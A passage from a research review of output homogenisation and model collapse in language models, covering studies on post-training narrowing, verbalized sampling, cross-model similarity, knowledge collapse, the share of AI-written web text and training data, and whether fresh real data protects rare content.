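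This is good evidence that the preference exists, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so part of it may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimate can't be used directly in the formula to predict how repetitive a chatbot will be.

Replacing human raters with models may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that models used as judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favors predictable writing when judging.

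Not every kind of post-training narrows a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Depending on the model and dataset, outputs were either less varied or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the target in both cases.

### Variety that a prompt can recover

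Preference training makes some answers very unlikely, but the formula never reduces a probability to zero. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a different request might elicit these unlikely answers. The most typical reply to a request for one joke about coffee is a particular joke, whereas a request for five typically produces a varied list. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each.

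They measured diversity with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for very similar texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. To get the diversity scores below, they subtracted the average similarity from 100% and averaged the results over several commercial and open models.

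| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in one reply | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for several answers at once, and less from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling, which asks for both, did no better than asking for all the answers together. Either method draws more varied answers from a model. When asked to list states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet named 20 of them, and "California" came up only 5 times in 100.

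*Verbalized Sampling* estimates that its prompting method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety therefore survives post-training, even though users rarely see it. The loss of rare items in recursive training is different, because no prompt can recover an isolated fact that was missing from all of the model's training data.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Users could escape one chatbot's habits by switching to another, unless the chatbots all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models do give similar answers. They collected about 26,000 real user requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for slogans and stories, and used 100 in the main experiment. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and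 describe 25 in detail.

A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 79% of the time. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, used several identical phrases when describing iPhone cases. The 50 most similar answers to each request, chosen from the combined output of 25 models, came from about eight different models on average.

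Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. During preference training, a reward model that scores one of several equally good answers too highly will push a chatbot towards that answer, even if the raters had no preference for familiar text.

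Jiang and colleagues do not establish why different models resemble each other. They suggest that shared training data or contamination by synthetic data may be the reason, so their results are compatible with recursive training as a partial cause.

Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the critique of model-collapse research described earlier, questions how similar the answers are in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). The original paper's reference point is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. In the original data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers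 to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the rest were spread across many other metaphors. In the data they obtained from the original researchers, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. The correction replaces two common answers with one dominant answer, so the models' answers still look narrow. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so this example exaggerates the general problem.

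The most serious gap is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might favour the same image. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that models had written most of them, so they left the results out.

Rewording the request did help. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, for example, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

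### Which topics post-training favours

Comparing a chatbot with its own base model tests the effect of post-training more directly. Peter and colleagues did this for eight families of open models, using 64 versions of a request for a one-sentence solution to climate change. Each model answered every version 50 times, and the researchers sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. The base models gave the most varied answers, and the larger post-trained models gave less varied answers than the smaller ones.

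Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the small base models. The paper describes it as almost 50 times more likely to appear after post-training, which overstates the change in frequency. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 92%, less than five times as often.

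Political and social approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer. Nuclear energy also came up less often in the open models, but much more often in the fast, inexpensive models from leading companies. When the researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness, post-trained models mentioned universal basic income and job retraining more often than base models did, and reforms affecting landlords and pensions less often.

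A diversity score alone would not reveal these shifts. Two chatbots could give equally varied answers while one leaves out economic reform and the other leaves out technology. Peter and colleagues argue that a widely used assistant could influence which policies the public regards as realistic.

The size of the effect partly reflects the wording of the requests. Many called for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, and assistants follow such instructions more closely than base models do. The comparison also starts after pre-training, so the baseline already lacks any variety lost through synthetic pre-training data. The comparison is strong evidence that post-training narrows answers, but it cannot measure how much recursive training contributes.

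### Knowledge collapse and shared use

In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), Andrew Peterson considered how narrow answers could affect human knowledge. Peter and colleagues report that he defines knowledge collapse as the gradual shrinking of the information available to people. Unlike model collapse, which damages models, knowledge collapse damages a society and could occur even if the models never changed.

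*Doom Researching* (2026) sets out Peterson's mechanism, which forms a loop:

1. Models produce text close to the centre of what they learned.
2. People who rely on models mostly encounter these central ideas.
3. The same ideas shape what people write.
4. Developers train later models on that writing, and the range narrows again.

Only the fourth step involves training. The first three depend on how narrow the models are and how much people rely on them.

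People may rely heavily on chatbots because asking one takes much less effort than searching a library. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves, copy each other or copy an AI system that follows the population's average. Easy copying left the population no better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The outcome improved when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. The danger therefore depends on people's habits as well as the models.

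Experiments on writing provide some evidence for the third step. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), Li, Liang and colleagues asked 379 people to write a short essay or story alone, with ChatGPT polishing their text, or by revising a first draft that ChatGPT wrote. Texts varied less from person to person when ChatGPT wrote the first draft. Participants chose between working alone and using ChatGPT, with pay rates set at random, so those who accepted help may have differed from those who refused it.

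The same participants were willing to give up an average of $0.85 from a $3 payment to get a first draft. Each writer benefits from the help, but the loss of variety appears only across many writers, so individuals have little reason to prevent it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises two earlier studies that also found a loss of variety. In one, AI help could improve the ratings of individual stories while making them more alike. In the other, writing essays with an early OpenAI assistant reduced the diversity of their content.

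### Measuring the range of claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. It found that newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones. If knowledge collapse were already under way in the models themselves, that range should have narrowed.

Each model answered 200 requests on each topic, such as one for an essay on democracy. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers then reduced the samples so that each covered the same proportion of the claims its source could make. Otherwise, they would have underestimated the variety of the most varied models, whose rare claims take more answers to appear.

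Their score, Hill-Shannon diversity, comes from ecology, where it measures the variety of species:

D = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Suppose a model makes four different claims about a historical figure. If each accounts for a quarter of the output, the score is 4. If one accounts for 85% and the others for 5% each, the score is 1.8, so the output is slightly less varied than one with two equally common claims. A score twice as high represents twice as much variety.

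Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, and the largest increases between versions came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. All the models still scored below a simple baseline, the text of up to 40 top Google results for each topic. The baseline averaged 3,110, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The true gap is probably larger because of how the researchers adjusted the samples.

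Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, raised the score by about 660 points. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 220 points higher and large ones about 190 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same claims more often. The gains over time therefore came from something other than size, which they do not identify.

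The score also does not show whose knowledge the claims represent. If a model replaced its three rarer claims about the historical figure with three equally rare ones, it would still score 1.8. Wright and colleagues therefore compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones for five of the countries, and the reverse was true for none. Retrieval helped most with topics from places such as the United States, for which the search results were more varied.

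This is the best available evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming narrower. It is weaker evidence about rare topics, because every topic tested had a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. The researchers also did not check whether the claims were true, so a model could raise its score by making many different mistakes.

### News that varies more and tells less

A study of Danish news shows that diversity can rise while information is lost. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) grouped 104,761 articles from 2022 by topic. They then simulated replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles with AI versions. Each version was a rewrite of one or two other articles on the same topic in the style of the outlet whose article it replaced.

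The effect depended on how similar the existing coverage was. Danish outlets publish much of the same copy from the national news agency, Ritzau, and articles on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.838. Replacing half of the coverage with DeepSeek-V3.2's rewrites of single articles lowered similarity to 0.809. With agency-based articles removed from the data, similarity started at 0.762, and rewriting by each of the three models tested raised it by 0.019 to 0.044. The AI versions had their own style, which added variety to near-identical articles and reduced it among articles that already differed.

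The gain in diversity also depended on the instructions. The researchers had asked for expansive, restructured versions. About half of the gain disappeared when they removed the instruction to make the text different, and a request for minimal editing produced almost no gain.

Across the simulations, the conditions that increased diversity the most also tended to omit the most names and numbers. In a comparison based on 1,700 articles, DeepSeek-V3.2 received the same agency text that a journalist had adapted, and left out 25.4% of the names of people, places and organisations, compared with 11.8% for the journalist.

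### Whether the results conflict

The four main studies seem to disagree about whether AI makes text more alike, but they compare different things.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity of answers to one request | Answers to unrelated requests | Very similar, even between models |
| Peter and colleagues | Topics in one-sentence answers | Base models | Fewer topics after post-training |
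| Wright and colleagues | Claims across 200 requests per topic | Older models and web search | Rising, but below search |
| Johansen and Baumann | Similarity of articles on one news topic | Human-written coverage | Depends on the existing coverage |

All four results can be true at once. A new model may contain more information about democracy than its predecessor and make more claims about it across 200 different requests, yet give almost the same answer every time one request is repeated. The news study measures how different the articles sound, so its diversity score can rise while the number of facts in the articles falls.

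Wright and colleagues and Peter and colleagues both found that larger models tend to be less varied. Their findings differ more on newer models. Peter and colleagues found that leading companies' models were somewhat more varied than the large open models but no more so than the small post-trained ones. Only Wright and colleagues followed several model families over time, so the evidence for a general improvement in variety comes largely from one study and from well-documented topics.

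Comparing chatbots with web search is more relevant to the loss of rare content than comparing them with older models. If people replace search with a chatbot, the range of claims they see can shrink even as chatbots improve.

### How narrow outputs could become training data

Preference training and recursive training can narrow outputs together, because text from preference-trained models can become training data for new models. Most AI-generated text on the web comes from post-trained assistants rather than base models, and developers also use assistants to rephrase documents and write training examples. If a new base model reproduced an assistant's output exactly and then went through the same preference training, the exponents in the earlier formula would multiply. Two rounds at γ = 2 would be equivalent to one at γ = 4, and joke A's share would rise from 50% to 88%. Human text in the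 training data would weaken this effect.

There is direct evidence that a model can learn a narrow pattern from its training examples. Stories by language models have often featured a lighthouse and a character called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand examples were apparently enough to produce it, although the finding alone does not show that an earlier model wrote those stories.

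An experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* suggests that narrow synthetic data can also make a model less capable. GPT-4.1 wrote sets of 1,000 maths problems, which the researchers used to train three small models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, averaged 40.7% on three maths tests without this training, 34.5% after training on problems requested one at a time, and 45.5% after training on problems from verbalized sampling. The other two models changed by about one point with the first set and gained 3 to 6 points with the second. The experiment covers only one generation of training and measures accuracy, not the variety of the trained models' answers.

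The loop can also operate without training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers collapsed when it retrieved documents it had written itself. The paper warns that people can also pass a model's choices back to it. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article about its list, the article contains the model's choices, but software that detects AI writing would not flag it because a person wrote the text. The benefit that Wright and colleagues found from retrieval therefore depends on the retrieved documents remaining varied.

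Repeated imitation does not always narrow text, at least over a few rounds. Johansen and Baumann ran part of their news simulation for three rounds, so that models increasingly rewrote articles by other models. When they replaced 10% or 25% of the articles in each round, coverage kept becoming more varied. When they replaced half, average similarity between articles fell from 0.838 to 0.809 in the first round but had risen again to 0.821 by the third, as pairs of AI-written articles came to dominate. They did not retrain any model between rounds, so the simulation does not test what happens to models that learn from this text.

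None of these studies traced the output of a widely used chatbot into the training data of a later base model and measured the variety lost. Experiments support the first steps of the loop, but how much variety the last step removes is unknown. The rising scores that Wright and colleagues found suggest that other improvements outweighed any such loss for well-documented topics up to 2025.

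## How much training data is now machine-written, and what kind it is

The danger of model collapse depends partly on how much training data is now machine-written. Three large studies have measured machine-written text on the web. Much less is public about developers' training sets, and some developers deliberately add trillions of synthetic tokens to theirs.

### Measurements of the web

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The earlier figure of one page in ten comes from the last snapshot, which includes pages much older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI authorship.

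Only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code, and Bestvater and colleagues caution that these pages are not a random sample. News sites and blogs often add dates automatically, while many shop and company pages have none. The 35% figure therefore applies only to dated pages and may be too high or too low for new pages in general.

The detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model that the company Pangram trained to score text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The researchers counted any page scoring at least 0.2, so the total includes human drafts that a chatbot substantially edited. In snapshots from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, presumably almost all by mistake.

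That error rate hardly affects the overall 10% figure, but it matters for university and government sites. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. For .gov, that was about five of 669 pages, too few to distinguish from false alarms.

The researchers also ran Pangram's more accurate commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but they would agree on about 90% by chance because both label most pages human. Their totals were close, so the overall trend is more reliable than the classification of any one page. Word counts also support the trend. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, although people may also have picked up the habit from chatbots.

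In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 5.1 million pages in many languages and got much higher figures. They estimate that 24% of all pages, and 33% of pages entirely in English, contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

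### Why one detector produced such different results

Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share it flagged. If a share θ of pages is machine-written, a detector flags

flagged = θ·s + (1 − θ)·f

Here s is the share of machine-written pages it catches and f is the share of human pages it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged − f) / (s − f)

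Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate, f, from pages collected before 2022, and the detection rate, s, from collections of text known to be machine-written. Their full model lets both rates vary with language, and lets f also vary with the length of the text and the type of site. On English test collections that the detector had not been trained on, s was about 0.72. With that value and Pew's 1% error rate, the simple formula raises Pew's 10% to only 13%.

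The choice of pages explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Pages that were too short or could not be read made up about 42% of Common Crawl's captures. If Pew's sample contained the same proportion of such pages and the detector flagged none of them, the machine-written share of its longer pages would be about 17%, or 22% after correction.

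A gap between 22% and 33% remains. The two teams used different thresholds and extracted the text differently. On English-only pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5%, compared with about 1% in Pew's samples. The correction should cancel out such differences only if s is accurate for ordinary webpages, and the researchers had no labelled sample of those.

Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, for English text. In their fitted model, it barely distinguished machine-written pages from human ones, so their estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. They also tried a commercial Pangram detector, but only on webpages from before 2022, and it flagged 2 of 20,100. That result confirms that the early flags were mistakes but does not check the recent estimates. The true share of machine-written English pages in mid-2026 was probably between a tenth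 and a third.

Both teams found much more AI text on commercial sites than on university and government ones. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. In the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least-connected group. The two least-connected groups accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since 2021.

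This pattern matters for rare content because the least-connected sites belong to small businesses, local clubs and individuals, and may be the only source for some local facts. A chatbot can keep those facts when it rewrites a page, but in the Danish news study described earlier, an AI rewrite left out more than twice as many names as a journalist's version did.

### What machine-written pages do to the mix

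*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33 monthly samples of newly archived English pages from the Internet Archive, taken between August 2022 and May 2025. It classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, using another of Pangram's commercial detectors. The match with Pew's 35% is partly coincidental, because Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three years and still online in July 2026.

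They then tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text. For each, they calculated a monthly measure and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's AI share.

| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Average similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Errors become more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | No |
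| Tone becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | How much compression software shrinks the text | −0.02 | No |
| Styles become uniform | Average similarity of style between pages | 0.24 | No |

Text in the archive became more similar in meaning and more positive in tone as AI text spread. A correlation over 33 months cannot show that AI text was the cause. The AI share rose over most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily, such as the mix of sites in the archive, would also correlate with it. The statistical test also treats the months as independent, which makes a correlation between two rising trends look like stronger evidence than it is.

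Comparing pages directly avoids the problem of timing. The average similarity was 0.070 between AI pages and 0.053 between other pages, and the average score for positive sentiment was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others. But AI text is especially common on commercial sites, which tend to have a positive tone regardless of who writes them, so the subject matter could explain part of both differences. A similarity of 0.070 is also very low, which means that two random AI pages still have little in common, unlike two chatbot answers to the same request.

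The four results without a significant correlation are weak evidence that nothing changed. With 33 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. For style, the plausible range for the correlation is about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the value found for meaning. The evidence on factual errors is even weaker, because fifty people each checked claims from five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages, or about eight a month. A moderate rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in samples that small.

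### From webpages to training tokens

A share of webpages is not a share of training tokens, because developers discard most of what they crawl and add text from elsewhere. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives unusually full figures for the company's own web crawl:

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 1.2 trillion |
| After removing adult content, blocked sites and other unwanted pages | 794 billion |
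| After removing exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 190 billion, including 73 billion in English |
| General English pages after quality filtering | 4.6 billion |

The last step kept only about 6% of the English pages. Such filtering can raise or lower the share of AI text. Removing near-duplicates eliminates many mass-produced pages, but quality filters favor clear, information-dense writing, and chatbots are good at producing text that appears to be both.

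Microsoft AI also removes AI text deliberately. It scores pages with its own detector, has people inspect suspicious sites, and drops whole sites that contain a lot of AI text. Scattered AI pages on otherwise human-written sites can survive this process.

Web pages are also only part of the training data. Microsoft AI prepared about 3.7 trillion tokens from PDFs and 7.4 trillion tokens of code for a model that trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase. It also added licensed books and journals. The web studies did not measure AI authorship in code. The company's listed filters for public code remove files produced by conventional software tools but include no specific test for code written by chatbots.

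Older archives dilute recent AI text. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008, so a developer who pools its snapshots gets many years of almost entirely human writing. But Microsoft AI keeps only the latest version of each Common Crawl page. If a site's owner has rewritten an old page with a chatbot, the company's Common Crawl data leaves out the human version, even though the archive still holds both. For that page, the process resembles replacement more than accumulation.

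A simple formula combines the two main routes. Let g be the share of tokens that the developer generates on purpose, w the web's share of the remaining tokens, and a the machine-written share of those web tokens. If the other sources contain no AI text, the total synthetic share is

g + (1 − g)·w·a

The table assumes that the web supplies 40% of the remaining tokens. The values are illustrative and do not describe any particular model.

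| Generated on purpose | Total if 10% of web tokens are AI text | Total if 30% are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 12% |
| 13% | 16% | 23% |
| 40% | 42% | 47% |

If a developer generates no training data itself, the synthetic share depends mostly on how well it filters web text. Even perfect filtering would remove only a small part of that share if the developer generates a lot of data.

### What developers disclose

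Developers differ widely in how much synthetic data they use. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data from language models in pre-training and did not distil other companies' models. Synthetic data made up 13% of the pre-training data for Laguna XS.2, a coding model from Poolside, according to Abdin and McHardy's 2026 conference talk *The Messy Reality of Scale*. For the largest Trinity model, the token counts given earlier suggest a share of up to 40%, if all the generated text went into the training mix.

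NVIDIA (2026) pre-trained its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model on more than 20 trillion tokens, including crawled and synthetic code, maths and science text. It gives the collection period as 2013 to December 2025, so the data includes text from well before ChatGPT and from a web that already contained a lot of AI writing.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about their training data, including whether they use synthetic data. According to the business news site PYMNTS, both companies list synthetic data as a general category and name no specific datasets, so their filings are about as vague as the Anthropic system card described earlier.

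A company can also keep synthetic data out of pre-training and still train on a model's output later. Microsoft AI's model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It attempted maths, science and coding problems, and training rewarded the successful attempts, so its own output was part of the training material. Unlike the models in the recursive training experiments, which learned to imitate earlier text, it learned from whether its attempts succeeded. The next section covers whether such checks protect rare content.

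The type of synthetic data matters as well as the amount. Developers know which text they generated themselves, which model wrote it and, for rephrased text, which page it came from, so they can limit its share or keep the original alongside it. AI text collected by a web crawl lacks this information, so developers have to estimate how much they have. The pre-training experiments described earlier used text that researchers generated on purpose, so they offer little guidance on unlabelled AI text that people published for other reasons.

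### Machine-written text in small languages

The web-wide figures are least reliable for small languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages without any English contained AI text in August 2026. But the detector, Open Pangram, detected only 36% of the AI text in their multilingual test collection. Over half of the non-English pages were also in languages that none of their test collections included.

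The estimate also largely leaves out older machine translation. The researchers assumed that the pre-2022 text their detector flagged was mostly human writing flagged by mistake, although websites had been publishing machine-translated text for years. For a small language, this older synthetic text may matter more than chatbot writing.

Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, examined 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation elsewhere on the web. About 57% of them appeared in three or more languages. These translations tended to be worse than those in only two languages, which suggests that software produced them. The 57% is a share of the translated sentences, though people sometimes take it as a share of the whole web. In less widely used languages, however, such translations made up a large fraction of all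 text online.

Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of text in a small language, so poor articles there can have an outsized effect. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic, a language with about 57,000 speakers, had written almost all the articles in its Wikipedia edition, many with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the edition, deleted most of them and eventually asked for it to be closed. Wikipedia's language committee agreed, partly because AI tools had often produced nonsense. Volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

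Errors in these articles can feed back into the tools that produced them. A translation model trained on a faulty article may repeat the article's invented words, and a volunteer who trusts the model may publish them in another article. Fluent speakers can break this loop, but small editions have few of them. Nobody appears to have traced a particular error through the whole loop, so how fast this happens is unknown.

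Developers also have less room to filter text in smaller languages. Microsoft AI could discard 94% of its deduplicated English pages and still have billions left. The same rate would leave about 600 documents in a language that started with 10,000. Filters built mainly for large languages may also work badly on smaller ones. Developers can instead keep poor text or translate good English text into the language. Translated text can teach a model more facts, but it may be less fluent, and its subject matter reflects what people write about in English.

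A figure for the whole training set would show none of this. If a language supplied 0.01% of the tokens and 60% of its text were machine-written, that text would add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall machine-written share.

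## Whether real data, selection and checking protect rare content

Developers can limit the damage from recursive training by adding new human data in every round, discarding poor synthetic examples, using data from several models instead of one, or detecting and removing machine-written text. Each method can reduce average error under the right conditions. Their effect on rare cases is much less certain, and selecting data for quality can remove those cases faster than recursive training alone.

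### How much fresh real data is enough

The 2024 stability proof by Bertrand and colleagues assumes that the first model is close to the real distribution and that the share of real data is large enough.

A simplified model with one parameter shows why both conditions matter. Let d_t be the parameter's distance from its correct value in round t, and suppose that training only on synthetic data would multiply this distance by k. If a share γ of the data is real and pulls the parameter back towards the correct value, then

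d_(t+1) = (1 − γ)·k·d_t

The error shrinks if (1 − γ)·k is below 1. When k is 1.25, for example, more than 20% of the data has to be real. k may be larger far from the correct value, so a poor first model may need much more real data.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that accumulating data can remove the need for a minimum share of real data. The paper studies a bell curve fitted to a growing pool. Each round adds a batch in which a share γ is real, and the fit does not distinguish real items from synthetic ones. For any fixed γ above zero, the estimated mean and spread converge to the true values. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, 1/ln t is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast.

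Early errors can take a very long time to shrink when little of the data is real. If batches are equal in size and a fraction γ of each is real, round t multiplies the error inherited from earlier rounds by about 1 − γ/t. The square of an early error therefore shrinks like t^(−2γ), while ordinary sampling noise shrinks like 1/t. When less than half of each batch is real, the inherited error shrinks more slowly than the noise and eventually becomes the larger of the two. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10^15 times as much if 1% is.

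The share of biographies with a rare feature is also an average, so the same calculation applies to it. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's examples, the pool starts with 20 real items and 90% of each new batch is synthetic. By the time the pool holds a million items, about 100,000 are real, but the pooled estimate is only as accurate as one from about 100 real items. A sample of that size is far too small to estimate how common a one-in-1,000 feature is, even though the pool contains about 100 real examples of it. Developers start with far more real data, so their early errors would be much smaller.

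The researchers also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The Fréchet inception distance improved from its starting value whenever some of the new data was real, but it improved more slowly as the synthetic share rose. When that share was large, the distance eventually stopped improving. Because it is an overall measure, it is a poor guide to how well the models produce any one rare kind of picture.

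### The claim that one real data point is enough

Press reports in 2026 suggested that a tiny amount of real data could prevent model collapse. In King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, the physicist Yasser Roudi says that "adding just one data point" prevents models from generating gibberish. The underlying paper was first posted as *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) and later appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. It covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve.

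In each round, the model learns from M items generated by its predecessor and m real ones. If m is zero, standard training leads to collapse. If m is at least 1, the parameters θ can instead settle into a stable pattern of variation, in which the probability of each value is proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q, θ))

Here q is the real distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula does not contain M, so one real item per round can prevent collapse no matter how many synthetic items are used with it.

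Preventing collapse is a low bar, however. The model keeps wandering, and its typical distance from the truth is about what one would expect from an estimate based on 2m real items. The formula can be applied to the feature found in one biography in 1,000, assuming that M is very large:

| Real biographies per round | Chance that the model makes the feature at least ten times too rare |
|---|---|
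| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The feature's average frequency over many runs stays correct because the feature is far too common in a few of them. In a single run, one real biography per round gives this feature almost no protection.

Reaching this stable pattern takes roughly M/m rounds. With a million synthetic items and one real one, it would take about a million rounds, so both the collapse and its prevention would be too slow to matter in practice. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of generative model, and says that the group still hopes to test larger neural networks.

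A second press story, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026), described a different kind of safeguard, a method published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that let models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data. The method, from *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), changes the training loss to leave out any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. The idea is that models assign unusually high probabilities to their own text, so leaving out these tokens puts more weight on less common material. The method does not reduce the real data a developer needs to any fixed minimum.

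The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters for six stages. At each stage, they regenerated all the earlier data and added a new batch of human text. The 2.3 figure measures how many rounds of regeneration passed before a model scored below 75% on a quiz about its training text (guessing would score 50%). It therefore describes a delay, not a safe proportion of synthetic data. After the last stage on Wikipedia text, the Llama model scored 71.4% with the new loss and 69.2% with the usual one.

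This quiz comes closer to measuring lost facts than perplexity does, but it does not separate facts that appeared once from those that appeared often. Flatter probabilities can also be mistaken for recovered variety. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found that focal loss, a related method that gives confident predictions less weight, left a self-trained model underconfident, and that changing a single temperature setting largely corrected this. A loss function can make a model less sure of common answers without teaching it a fact that has disappeared from the data.

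### A rare class that only appears safe

Few studies have directly tested how fresh data affects rare cases. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) ran one such test in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Each image generator learned from 128 pictures of T-shirts and bags, some of them real and the rest made by the previous generator.

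In the main test, a fifth of the real pictures showed bags. The researchers tracked the share of all images that a classifier counted as bags, and the share that showed typical bags, meaning those the classifier recognised at least as clearly as the median real bag. A sequence of generators failed if the share of typical bags had fallen by more than half after six rounds. In some sequences, the researchers also added noise to the synthetic images before reusing them.

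| Real share of each training set | Noise added to synthetic images | Sequences that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | 42% |
| 56% | No | 9% |
| 56% | Yes | 35% |
| 88% | Yes | 8% |

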